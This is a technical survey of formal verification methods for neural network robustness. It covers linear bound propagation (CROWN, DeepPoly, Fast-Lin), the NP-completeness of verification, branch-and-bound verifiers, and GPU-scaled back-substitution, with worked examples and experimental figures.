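For property B, A = (1, 1, −1) and d = 1.5. Now h1 and h2 take their lower lines α1 z1 and α2 z2, and the stable neuron gives h3 = x1 + 1 exactly. The result is

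fB ≥ (α1 + α2 − 1) x1 + (α1 − α2) x2 + 0.5.

CROWN and DeepPoly set each slope to 0 or 1. With both at 0, the bound is 0.5 − x1, and with both at 1, it is 0.5 + x1. With one at 0 and the other at 1, it is 0.5 + x2 or 0.5 − x2. All four combinations give a minimum of −0.5, the same as IBP. Fast-Lin sets both slopes to 0.5, so both inputs cancel and the bound is 0.5, the true minimum.

The shape of the input region also matters. Suppose the region is the disc of radius 1 around the centre instead of the square. Then z1 and z2 lie between −√2 and √2. Their upper lines keep the slope 0.5, but the intercept falls from 1 to about 0.71, and the linear bound becomes fA ≥ 1.086 − x1. Since ‖(−1, 0)‖_2 = 1, the bound's minimum over the disc is about 0.086, which is enough to prove property A on the disc. The improvement comes entirely from the narrower pre-activation bounds.

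### Bounds for the hidden layers, and the cost

Step 1 needs the bounds l and u of every hidden neuron. In the first layer, they come directly from the input region. For the second layer, we treat each pre-activation as if it were the network's output and back-substitute to get its lower and upper bounds. We can then draw the lines for the second layer and move on to the third. Each hidden layer after the first therefore needs its own backward pass to the input.

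IBP could supply the hidden bounds with less computation, but wider bounds make the triangles larger. Singh and colleagues add a second hidden layer after z1 and z2, which includes the neuron h1 + h2. IBP bounds this neuron by [0, 4]. Back-substitution gives h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2, so the upper bound is 3, compared with a true maximum of 2.

The lower bound in this example depends on the slope α. With α = 0 it is 0, which is exact. With α = 1, back-substitution gives h1 + h2 ≥ 2x1, so the lower bound is −2. A verifier using this bound would classify the neuron as unstable, even though a sum of two activations can never be negative. Back-substitution is therefore not always better than IBP. Both methods give valid bounds, so a verifier that has computed both can keep the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound.

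Suppose a network has m hidden layers of n neurons each and about n inputs. Bounding all n neurons of layer k requires k − 1 products of two n × n matrices, each with about n³ multiplications. Over all layers this makes 1 + 2 + ... + (m − 1) = m(m − 1)/2 products, so the number of multiplications grows as m²n³, the figure that Zhang and colleagues give for CROWN. Doubling the depth multiplies the work by about four, and doubling the width by eight. For IBP the factors are two and four.

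The final pass for the margin takes much less computation, because A has a single row and each product takes n² multiplications. For six hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, the final pass needs about 6 million multiplications, while the lower bounds for the hidden layers need about 16 billion, and the upper bounds can need as many again. Wong and Kolter called the hidden bounds the "poorest-scaling aspect" of their approach and considered it infeasible for ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs. Later implementations run on graphics processors, which are well suited to matrix products.

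### Wong and Kolter's dual network

Wong and Kolter start from a linear program, which minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Their program minimises the margin over the input region, and its constraints are the equations of every linear layer and the triangle relaxation of every unstable ReLU. A standard solver can handle this, but it would have to run once for each wrong label of each image, on a problem with as many variables as the network has activations.

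Every linear minimisation problem has a dual, which is a maximisation problem. Any feasible choice of the dual's variables, optimal or not, gives a lower bound on the original minimum. Wong and Kolter show how to compute such a choice in a single backward pass through the network. Their variables, written ν, start as the negative of the output's coefficients. At each linear layer, the pass multiplies them by the transposed weights. At an unstable neuron, it multiplies a positive ν by u/(u − l) and a negative ν by a factor α, which can take any value between 0 and 1.

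This is the same sign rule as in back-substitution. Since ν is −A, a positive ν corresponds to a negative coefficient, which takes the upper line with slope u/(u − l). Substituting −A for ν in the dual formula for the bound gives A x0 + d − ε‖A‖_1 term by term. The slope that back-substitution leaves free is therefore a free variable of the dual program.

Wong and Kolter fixed α = u/(u − l), the slope of the upper line, instead of using this freedom. This choice makes the factor independent of the sign and the whole backward pass linear.

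### Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly

For speed, Fast-Lin uses the same slope for both lines. The upper and lower bounds on a neuron then have the same coefficients of x and differ only in the constant, so one sequence of matrix products can be used for both. Weng and colleagues point out that Fast-Lin's procedure for the layer bounds coincides with Wong and Kolter's.

Fast-Lin also computes the same bounds as DeepZ when the input region is a box and the arithmetic is exact. DeepZ writes an unstable activation as λz plus an unknown amount between 0 and 2μ, where 2μ is the intercept of Fast-Lin's upper line. For a lower bound, Fast-Lin's back-substitution and the zonotope's worst case both set this amount to 2μ when the activation's coefficient is negative and to 0 when it is positive. Since the first layer's bounds are identical, so are the second layer's, and so on to the output. This is why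 both methods get −0.5 on property A and 0.5 on property B.

CROWN allows the two lines to have different slopes. Its usual rule picks the lower line that leaves the smallest area between the two lines. This area is

(u − l)(u − α(u + l))/2.

The formula is linear in α, so its minimum is always at one end of the range. If u is larger than |l|, the neuron is active over most of its interval and the best slope is 1, which gives the line h ≥ z. If u is smaller, the neuron is mostly inactive and the best slope is 0, which gives h ≥ 0.

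DeepPoly uses the same criterion. The two rules differ only when u = |l|, where CROWN uses a slope of 1 and DeepPoly uses 0. Both unstable neurons in the running example meet this condition. Since u + l = 0, α drops out of the area formula and every slope gives the same area, 4. But the bound on fB still ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 depending on the slopes.

The area is therefore only a rough guide, because it measures the error at one neuron and doesn't account for what the rest of the network does with that neuron's output. The best slope also depends on the quantity being bounded. For h1 + h2 alone, slope 0 gives the best lower bound, while for fB, which subtracts h3, the best slope is 0.5. Later methods adjust the slopes for each specification by gradient ascent.

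| Method | Derived from | Lower slope of an unstable ReLU | Lower bound on fA | Lower bound on fB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter | Dual linear program | u/(u − l) | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fast-Lin | Lines and signs | u/(u − l) | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| CROWN | Lines and signs | 1 if u ≥ \|l\|, otherwise 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| DeepPoly | Abstract interpretation | 1 if u > \|l\|, otherwise 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

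DeepPoly describes the procedure in the language of program analysis. For each variable in the network, it stores a lower and an upper linear constraint, which may refer only to earlier variables, and two numeric bounds, l and u. General polyhedra can have exponentially many constraints, but DeepPoly stores at most two linear constraints per variable. To compute l and u for a new neuron, it substitutes these constraints backwards through the network.

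The numeric bounds that DeepPoly stores for a neuron must contain every value that its linear constraints allow. If DeepPoly uses the lower line h ≥ z, it therefore records l, which is negative, as the activation's lower bound, even though a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Singh and colleagues impose this containment requirement to keep the computation efficient. Unlike Fast-Lin, DeepPoly also accounts for floating-point rounding errors.

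### Tanh, sigmoid and other activations

Back-substitution only requires the ReLU to lie between two lines on the interval [l, u], so it works for any other activation function that can be bounded this way. Wong and Kolter's method and Fast-Lin handle only ReLUs, while DeepZ already covered tanh and sigmoid. CROWN gives explicit lines for tanh, sigmoid and arctan, and DeepPoly gives them for tanh, sigmoid and max pooling, which outputs the largest of its inputs.

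Tanh, sigmoid and arctan are S-shaped curves, which bend upwards for negative z and downwards for positive z. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- If l ≥ 0, the curve bends downwards throughout. The line joining its two end points lies below it, and any tangent lies above it.
- If u ≤ 0, the curve bends upwards throughout. The line joining the end points lies above it, and any tangent lies below it.
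- If l < 0 < u, the upper line starts at the left end point and touches the curve at some point d ≥ 0. The lower line starts at the right end point and touches the curve at some d ≤ 0.

There is no simple formula for d in the last case, so CROWN finds it by binary search. If the point of contact would lie outside the interval, the line through both end points takes the tangent's place. For tanh on [−2, 2], the upper line touches the curve near z = 0.77, and rounding its coefficients up slightly gives

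0.582z − 0.2 ≤ tanh(z) ≤ 0.582z + 0.2.

Both the lower and upper lines can now have intercepts, so the table for step 1 needs an intercept for the lower line as well. The algorithm is otherwise unchanged. But a smooth activation has no stable neurons in the sense used for ReLUs, because its curve is never exactly straight. Every neuron with a non-trivial interval therefore adds some error.

CROWN can also bound an activation from below with a parabola instead of a line. With suitable choices, the final minimisation becomes a convex quadratic problem, which projected gradient descent can solve. For a network with two layers, the minimisation can be done directly over the input region. In deeper networks the parabola depends on hidden activations, so their bounds have to be used as constraints instead.

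### How tight the bounds were in experiments

Wong and Kolter trained networks to minimise the worst loss that their bound allows. Their MNIST network had two convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at many places in the image, and two fully connected layers. It misclassified 1.80% of the unmodified test images. With pixel changes of up to 0.1, the method could not certify 5.82% of the test images, and PGD found misclassifications for 4.11%. The true share of images that such changes can cause the network to misclassify lies between these two figures.

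A network of the same design with standard training had an ordinary error of 1.07%, but PGD attacks succeeded on 81.68% of the images and the method certified none. Training with the bound took about 5 hours on one graphics card, 100 to 1,000 times as long as standard training. Gowal and colleagues later used IBP to train a network that left only 2.92% of images uncertified at the same ε. Their networks and training schedules were different, but the comparison shows that training with a tighter bound doesn't necessarily produce a better network.

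Weng and colleagues instead measured existing networks. For each of 100 MNIST images and a randomly chosen wrong label, they looked for the largest ε at which a method can still rule out that label. Since l and u depend on ε, there is no direct formula, so they used a binary search. On a network small enough for the exact verifier Reluplex, with two layers of 20 neurons, the average results for box-shaped regions were:

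- Fast-Lin: 0.0309
- Linear programming with the triangle relaxation: 0.0319
- True distance to the nearest misclassified input (Reluplex): 0.0777
- Smallest change found by an attack: 0.0806

Fast-Lin certified only about 40% of the true distance. Solving the linear program closed very little of the gap, so most of the loss on this network comes from the triangle relaxation itself rather than from reducing it to two lines. The pattern was the same with three layers. Fast-Lin certified 0.0229 and the best linear programming variant certified 0.0246, while the true distance was 0.0682.

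Fast-Lin's main advantage is speed. On a two-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer, it took 0.16 seconds per image to certify a perturbation radius of 0.0308, while linear programming took 20.8 seconds to certify 0.0339. A much older approach, which multiplies together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change in its input, certified 0.0026 on the same network. On a four-layer network, it certified only 0.00001, compared with 0.0082 for Fast-Lin.

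Weng and colleagues also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the smallest input change that alters the label to within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of neurons. The size of a change here is the sum of the absolute changes to all inputs. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't explain the gap on any particular network.

Zhang and colleagues tested CROWN on the same ReLU networks and images as Fast-Lin. The following averages are for box-shaped regions and random wrong labels. The attack column gives the smallest change at which an attack succeeded.

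| Network | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Gain | Attack | Time per image, Fast-Lin and CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0308 | 0.0335 | 9% | 0.129 | 0.18 s, 0.17 s |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.0222 | 0.0258 | 16% | 0.148 | 0.78 s, 1.37 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0082 | 0.0100 | 21% | 0.130 | 1.5 s, 3.6 s |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.0017 | 0.0021 | 25% | 0.024 | 20 s, 37 s |
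| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.0013 | 0.0017 | 26% | 0.022 | 9.0 s, 17 s |

CROWN's slopes of 0 or 1 did better on average on all these networks, although Fast-Lin did better on property B. The gain grew with depth, because tighter bounds in one layer also tighten the lines in all later layers. CROWN took about twice as long as Fast-Lin on the deeper networks, because its slopes depend on the sign of each coefficient and the upper and lower bounds therefore no longer share their matrix products.

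The ratio of the attack's change to the certified change also grows with depth, from 4 on the two-layer network to about 13 on the four-layer and seven-layer ones. The smallest change that alters the classification lies between the two, and Reluplex could not determine it for networks of this size. The MNIST attacks succeeded at about the same size of change for all three depths, while CROWN's certified change fell by a factor of more than three. This suggests that much of the decline comes from error accumulating in the bounds. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 in the usual 255 steps, the 0.0017 certified on the seven-layer network is less than half a step.

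To test other activations, Zhang and colleagues trained MNIST networks with three layers of 1,024 neurons. CROWN certified average changes of 0.0258 with ReLU, 0.0212 with sigmoid, 0.0136 with arctan and 0.0118 with tanh. It took 1.8 seconds per image with the smooth activations and 1.4 with ReLU. There was no exact verifier to compare with, so these figures don't show whether the tanh network was less robust or its bounds were looser.

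Singh and colleagues report that DeepPoly was more precise than Fast-Lin, AI2 and DeepZ in their experiments. It also handles convolutional networks, which Fast-Lin did not. Besides brightness changes, they proved robustness to rotation, which they believe nobody had done before. They let each pixel vary within an interval and consider every rotation of every such image up to a given angle. Rotation mixes neighbouring pixels, and a single box containing the results for all the angles is too large for a proof. So they cut the range of angles into small pieces, enclose the images for each piece in a box, and run DeepPoly on every box. If all the proofs succeed, the label is the same for the entire range.

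## Branch and bound with linear programs (2017 to 2020)

All the bounding methods described so far give a negative lower bound for property A, although the property is true. The linear program (LP) made of all triangle relaxations does no better. Its minimum, the LP bound, is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, reached at x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and h1 = h2 = 1.5, a point on both upper lines. At this input, both true activations are 1. To prove the property, a verifier has to divide the problem into cases and bound each one separately.

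### Why exact verification is NP-complete

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if someone given the right hint can quickly confirm a "yes" answer. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

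The proof translates 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem, into a verification problem. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all the clauses at once. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, give a version that needs only one hidden layer. Each variable becomes an input x_i between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. Written as a specification f(x) > 0, their network is

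f(x) = Σ_i [1/2 − ReLU(x_i − 1/2) − ReLU(1/2 − x_i)] + Σ_clauses ReLU(1 − s),

where s adds up the three entries of a clause, with 1 − x_i standing for "not x_i".

The term in square brackets is the distance from x_i to the nearer of 0 and 1, so it is zero only if x_i is 0 or 1. For such inputs, a clause's term is 0 if at least one of its entries is true, and 1 otherwise. For example, the clause "a or b or not c" becomes ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 only when a = b = 0 and c = 1. No term is negative, so f(x) = 0 exactly when x is a satisfying assignment. The property f(x) > 0 therefore holds on the whole box if and only if the formula has no satisfying assignment.

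The same network shows why relaxation alone cannot settle every case. Suppose each clause contains three different variables. The true minimum of f is then 0 if the formula is satisfiable and at least 1 if it is not, but the LP bound is 0 in both cases. The LP can set every input to 1/2, where the upper lines allow the two ReLUs of each variable to add up to 1/2 instead of their true sum of 0. Every clause then has s = 1.5, so its term can be 0 as well. A relaxation that always gave the exact minimum would decide 3-SAT, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time relaxation can be exact for all networks.

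The original proof had two gaps. One was in the step meant to force each input close to 0 or 1, where Katz and colleagues required ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange point out that every x between 0 and 1 meets this condition. At x = 1/2, for instance, the expression is 0 for any small ε. Katz and colleagues repaired this step in a later version. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) turns logical formulas into 96 test problems for verifiers. To do so, it uses x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero only at 0 and 1 and needs a single ReLU.

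The other gap is that Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the hint, without ruling out that it takes an enormous number of digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange use the signs of the ReLUs instead. Once every sign is fixed, the network is linear, and solving an LP determines in polynomial time whether a counterexample with these signs exists. Verification therefore takes polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs, however many inputs they have.

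A false property has a short refutation, but no known kind of proof is short for every true property. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that proving robustness is co-NP-complete.

### Reluplex, Planet and mixed-integer programming

An obvious complete method is to solve one LP for every combination of signs of the ReLU inputs, which means up to 2^300 LPs for a network with 300 ReLUs. The verifiers of 2017 tried to avoid solving most of these LPs.

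Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for LPs. It treats z and h of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows h to differ from ReLU(z). Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network that adds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), asking whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output of at least 0.5. All variables start at 0. Reluplex raises the output to 0.5, which requires h = 0.5 for the first ReLU. Its z is still 0, so Reluplex raises z to 0.5 as well, and the linear equations then give x = 0.5. These values satisfy all the constraints, so Reluplex has found its answer without splitting the problem into cases. It splits the problem into one case with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0 only if it has to repair the same ReLU five times.

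Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems about the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, with a limit of 4 hours each. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The commercial solver Gurobi solved three, each within a second, and timed out on the other five. The remaining solvers each solved at most two. Reluplex also proved a harder property for 41 networks, taking about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total, and timed out on four others. For this property, the longest chain of nested splits averaged 47, far fewer than the 300 ReLUs in each network. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the signs of all the others.

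Planet, the verifier from Ehlers (2017), *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, chooses signs for the ReLUs one after another with a satisfiability solver, a program for logical problems such as 3-SAT. Planet then solves an LP, with triangle relaxations for the remaining ReLUs, to check whether a counterexample is still possible. If it is not, Planet looks for a small group of these signs that is enough to rule one out, and excludes that combination from the rest of the search. On a small MNIST network with 18 ReLUs and 48 max-pooling neurons, Planet took 1 minute 47 seconds to prove that pixel changes of up to 8% cannot make the network classify a certain image of a 3 as a 4. With changes of up to 12%, it had no answer after four hours.

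Mixed-integer programming leaves the search to a general solver for linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues give each unstable ReLU a variable a that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the constraints force h = z, and if a = 0, they force h = 0. The solver first allows any a between 0 and 1. The two upper limits on h then meet at a = (z − l)/(u − l), which gives h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper line of the triangle. Without its whole-number condition, the mixed-integer program is therefore the LP of triangle relaxations.

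Since l and u appear in the constraints, tighter pre-activation bounds reduce the search. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and solve LPs only for neurons whose sign it can't determine. On their MNIST network with 121 unstable neurons per image, verification took 3.5 seconds, nearly all of it for computing these bounds, and the search visited only 1.9 subproblems on average. When they computed the bounds for all possible images instead of the box around one image, the search visited 650 subproblems on average and took 56 seconds.

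### One algorithm for all of them

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, show that these verifiers are all forms of branch and bound, a much older method for finding the minimum of a function. They had already outlined this account in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017). For a specification f(x) > 0, the algorithm keeps a list of open subdomains. It first bounds the whole problem and, if the bound is not positive, puts it on the list. It then repeats these steps:

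1. **Pick** an open subdomain and remove it from the list. Bunel and colleagues take the one with the smallest lower bound.
2. **Branch.** Split it into two subdomains that together cover it, by halving the interval of one input or by fixing the sign of one unstable ReLU.
3. **Bound.** Compute a lower bound on f for each of the two.
4. **Look for a counterexample.** Run the network on an input from each subdomain, for example the one at which the LP reached its minimum. If f ≤ 0 there, stop: the property is false.
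5. **Prune.** Discard a subdomain if its lower bound is positive or if no input satisfies its constraints. Put it on the list otherwise.

If the list is empty, the property is true. The discarded subdomains cover the whole input region, and none of them contains a counterexample.

The verifiers differ in how they branch and bound:

| Verifier | What it splits | How it bounds an unstable ReLU |
|---|---|---|
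| Reluplex | ReLUs it has repaired too often | h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u |
| Planet | ReLUs, in an order set by the satisfiability solver | Triangle relaxation |
| Mixed-integer programming | ReLUs, in an order set by the general solver | Triangle relaxation |
| ReluVal | Inputs | Symbolic intervals |

Reluplex's relaxation is looser than the triangle relaxation because its upper limit on h doesn't depend on z. For property A, it allows h1 = h2 = 2 and gives the same lower bound as IBP, −1.5.

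### The tree for property A

Verifying property A with triangle relaxations and ReLU splitting takes two splits. Each row below gives the linear lower bound on fA for one subdomain and the minimum of that bound over the subdomain.

| Subdomain | Lower bound on fA | Minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 0.5 − x1 | −0.5, where x1 = 1 | Split z1 |
| z1 < 0 | 1.5 − 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 | 0.5, at (1, −1) | Closed |
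| z1 ≥ 0 | 1.5 − 1.5x1 − 0.5x2 | −0.5, at (1, 1) | Split z2 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2x1 | 0.5, where x1 = 1 | Closed |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 < 0 | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5, at (1, 1) | Closed |

If z1 < 0, then h1 = 0, and h2 alone can't bring fA below 0.5. If z1 ≥ 0, then h1 = z1 exactly, but the relaxation still allows h2 = 1 at the corner (1, 1), where its true value is 0. Splitting on the sign of z2 removes this error. The three closed subdomains are the leaves of the tree and together prove the property, whereas checking every combination of signs would have required four subdomains.

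### Why the search ends, and how large the tree can grow

The verifier is complete because it can keep splitting until the LP is exact. Each split fixes the sign of one ReLU, so a branch of the tree contains at most n splits if the network has n unstable ReLUs. After those splits, every ReLU is linear and the LP describes the network exactly on the subdomain. If the minimum is positive, the subdomain closes. If it is zero or negative, the minimizing input is a real counterexample. If the constraints contradict each other, no input has this combination of signs and the subdomain also closes.

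This argument requires the LP to include the split constraints. Property B illustrates this, even though the LP proves it without any split. If z1 < 0 and z2 < 0, then fB = 0.5 − x1, which has a minimum of −0.5 over the whole square. But the two constraints add up to 2x1 < 0, so x1 is negative and fB is above 0.5. A method that sets h1 = h2 = 0 but ignores the constraints would still have a lower bound of −0.5, with no ReLU left to split. β-CROWN later used multipliers to include these constraints in back-substitution.

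In the worst case, no subdomain closes before all its ReLUs have a sign, and the tree has 2^n leaves. Exponential growth does not require an unusual network. Take k separate copies of the running example, each with its own two inputs, and let

F = 0.5 + the sum of (fA − 0.5) over all copies.

The true minimum of F is 0.5. But each copy whose splits have not yet reached one of the three leaves above lowers the bound by 1, so a subdomain closes only when all k copies have reached a leaf. The tree therefore has 3^k leaves for 2k ReLUs, whatever order the verifier splits them in. For 20 ReLUs there are 59,049 leaves, and for 100 about 7 × 10^23. A person would bound each copy separately and add the results, but branch and bound on ReLUs does not use this structure.

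### Splitting inputs or splitting ReLUs

Halving an input's interval can tighten the pre-activation bounds in every layer, and neither half is ever empty. Fixing the sign of a ReLU's pre-activation makes the relaxation of that neuron exact, but it tends to tighten the bounds in earlier layers only slightly. Input splitting should therefore work well when the network has few inputs.

The number of boxes needed depends on which input the verifier halves. With triangle relaxations, verifying property A takes five boxes if the verifier always bisects the longest side, starting with x1. Bisecting only x1 takes three boxes (x1 from −1 to 0, from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1), as many as ReLU splitting. Bunel and colleagues tested two ways of choosing the input. Their method BaB bisects the longest side, while BaBSB tries halving each input, quickly computes a lower bound for each half with Wong and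 Kolter's formula, and chooses the input for which the lower of the two bounds is highest.

Splitting the input domain works poorly when a network has many inputs. Halving the range of one pixel out of 784 barely changes the pre-activations, and BaBSB has to try every pixel before each split. A ReLU in a later layer depends on many pixels, so fixing the sign of its input can exclude much more of what the relaxation allows.

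The number of inputs is only a rough guide. Bunel and colleagues also built small networks with 5 to 25 inputs whose neurons are strongly correlated within each layer. Mixed-integer programming did best on these networks and input splitting did worst. Verification can be hard even with a single input. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) encodes a 3-SAT assignment in the base-4 digits of one number, with 1 for true and 3 for false, and shows that verification is NP-hard for inputs of this form.

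Unlike ReLU splitting, input splitting is also not guaranteed to terminate. If the minimum of f is exactly 0, the algorithm can keep shrinking the boxes around the minimum without ever proving a positive bound or finding the counterexample.

### Experiments, and the cost of one linear program per subdomain

Bunel and colleagues ran all the methods on a single processor core. On 188 ACAS Xu properties, each with five inputs and a two-hour limit, Reluplex solved 79.26%. BaBSB solved 98.40% within one hour, and it reached 79.26% about 100 times as fast as Reluplex. The comparison slightly favours the new methods because they used Gurobi for their LPs, while Reluplex and Planet used a free solver that may be slower.

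Most of the gain came from two changes. The first was a better rule for choosing which input to split. BaBSB differs from BaB only in this rule, and on a sample of 20 properties the change reduced the number of subdomains by a factor of ten. The second was recomputing the pre-activation bounds after every split. The method reluBaB does this but otherwise splits and relaxes ReLUs as Planet does, and it solved far more properties than Planet. BaB did only slightly better than reluBaB, so on these networks tighter bounds mattered more than whether the method split inputs or ReLUs.

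The tighter bounds also made each subdomain much slower to process:

| Method | What it splits | Average time per subdomain |
|---|---|---|
| BaB | Inputs | 2.11 s |
| BaBSB | Inputs | 1.81 s |
| reluBaB | ReLUs | 1.69 s |
| Reluplex | ReLUs | 0.30 s |
| Mixed-integer programming | ReLUs | 0.017 s |
| Planet | ReLUs | 0.0015 s |

The first three methods solve two LPs per neuron to update its lower and upper bounds, which can mean hundreds of LPs per subdomain even for a network with 300 ReLUs. Solving them was worthwhile on ACAS Xu because it avoided so many splits.

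Bunel and colleagues compared methods on two image networks, an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs and a smaller version with 1,226. They first tested easy properties, selected because mixed-integer programming could solve them within 100 seconds. In the same time, reluBaB, Planet and Reluplex solved none of these properties, and BaBSB solved only some. Their new method, BaBSR, did better than mixed-integer programming. It updates the pre-activation bounds with formulas that take little compute, solves a single LP per subdomain, and uses a quick estimate to choose which ReLU to split. On the full set of properties, with a limit of one hour each, BaBSR was clearly ahead on the larger network. On the smaller one, its lead shrank as the properties became harder, and mixed-integer programming was slightly better on the hardest.

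Even one LP per subdomain was too slow for large networks. An LP took 0.17 seconds on the smaller network and more than 2 seconds on the larger one. In an hour, the larger network therefore allowed fewer than 1,800 LPs, or 900 splits at two LPs each, which is too few to complete a tree with ten splits on every branch, since that tree has 1,023 splits.

The LP has variables for every neuron, and the simplex algorithm solves it in a long series of steps, each starting from the result of the last. A graphics processor does little to speed this up, because its speed comes from doing thousands of similar calculations at once. Bunel and colleagues called the LPs the main bottleneck of branch and bound. They proposed computing the pre-activation bounds on graphics processors and developing an LP solver that exploits the layered structure of neural networks.

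## Back-substitution on GPUs and for general architectures (2020 to 2026)

Back-substitution with fixed slopes gives looser bounds than an LP, but a graphics processor (GPU) can compute hundreds of them in the time a solver needs for one LP. *Fast and Complete* replaced most of the LPs in branch and bound with back-substitution and kept BaBSR's rule for choosing which ReLU to split. On a wide CIFAR-10 network, BaBSR processed an average of 455 branches per property, at about 7.3 seconds each, and reached the one-hour time limit on half the properties. The new verifier processed an average of 53,481 branches, at about 0.007 seconds each, and timed out on 8.5% of the properties. It also adjusted the slopes by gradient ascent, which the next section explains.

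### Batches of matrix products

A simplex solver goes through a different series of steps for each LP, but back-substitution performs the same matrix products in the same order for every subdomain. A GPU can therefore process many subdomains together. For B subdomains, S specifications and a layer i with n_i neurons, the arrays have these shapes:

| Quantity | Shape |
|---|---|
| Coefficients A | B × S × n_i |
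| Constants d | B × S |
| Pre-activation bounds l and u | B × n_i each |
| Slopes α, if adjusted separately for each specification | B × S × n_i |
| Weights W(i) | n_i × n_(i−1), shared by all subdomains |

Since the weights are shared, the GPU can stack all B·S rows of A into one matrix and multiply it by W(i) in a single operation. With 400 subdomains, nine specifications and layers of 1,024 neurons, the stacked matrix has 3,600 rows and takes about 15 MB.

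The first split of property A in the running example shows the stacking on a small scale. If z1 < 0, the first ReLU has slope 0, and if z1 ≥ 0, it has slope 1. In both subdomains, the second ReLU keeps its upper line, with slope 0.5 and intercept 1. After the ReLU step, both constants are 1.5 and the stacked coefficients are

- (0, −0.5, 0) for z1 < 0
- (−1, −0.5, 0) for z1 ≥ 0.

Multiplying this 2 × 3 matrix by the 3 × 2 weight matrix gives the rows (−0.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −0.5). These are the coefficients of x1 and x2 in the two bounds from the search tree, whose minima are 0.5 and −0.5.

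*Fast and Complete* used batches of 200 to 400 subdomains. Li and colleagues report that by 2026 α,β-CROWN could process tens of thousands at once.

### Convolutions and GPUPoly

The matrix of a convolutional layer is almost entirely zeros, so an ordinary matrix product would mostly multiply by zero. Back-substitution can instead use a transposed convolution, which multiplies each output's coefficient by the weights of the filter (the layer's small set of weights) and adds up the products for each input. For example, if a filter computes z1 = h1 + 2h2 and z2 = h2 + 2h3, the transposed convolution turns the coefficients (1, −1) of z1 − z2 into the coefficients (1, 1, −2) on h1, h2 and h3.

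*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre et al., 2020) presents GPUPoly, a verifier built around this operation. It computes the same bounds as DeepPoly. To bound one neuron, GPUPoly keeps coefficients only for the earlier neurons that can influence it. In a convolutional network, these form a block. If the block is w positions wide in one layer, it is (w − 1)s + f positions wide in the layer before, where f is the filter width and s is the stride. With 3 × 3 filters and a stride of 1, the block grows from 1 × 1 to 3 × 3 to 5 × 5. In a layer of 32 × 32 positions, GPUPoly then keeps coefficients for 25 positions instead of 1,024.

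On a convolutional MNIST network with 88,000 neurons, DeepPoly took a median of 271 seconds per image on a 14-core processor, while GPUPoly took 0.27 seconds. This is a speed-up of about 1,000 times, although the text of the paper gives 250 times as the largest speed-up on normally trained networks.

### auto_LiRPA: one rule per operation

GPUPoly handles networks of linear layers and ReLUs. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) wanted to compute bounds for any architecture without a new derivation each time. Their library, auto_LiRPA, treats a network as a computation graph, in which nodes are operations such as matrix products, additions or ReLUs, and edges carry results from one operation to the next. The library reads this graph from a model written in PyTorch, a deep learning framework.

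Each type of operation has its own rule. Given coefficients A on the operation's output, the rule returns coefficients on each of its inputs and a constant. For linear layers and activation functions, the rules are the two steps of back-substitution already described. Other operations need new rules, for example:

- An addition passes A on unchanged to both inputs.
- A product xy of two variable quantities uses planes. If x ≥ p and y ≥ q, then (x − p)(y − q) ≥ 0, so xy ≥ qx + py − pq.

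The rule for products is needed for transformers, the architecture behind language models, which multiply computed quantities by each other.

The algorithm keeps a coefficient matrix A_i for every node i and maintains the inequality

f ≥ Σ_i A_i h_i + d.

At the start, only the output node has non-zero coefficients. The algorithm picks a node, applies its rule, adds the returned coefficients to those already stored at the node's inputs, and sets the node's own coefficients to zero. The inequality still holds for the same reason as in layer-by-layer back-substitution. The algorithm repeats these steps until only the network's inputs have non-zero coefficients, which gives a linear bound.

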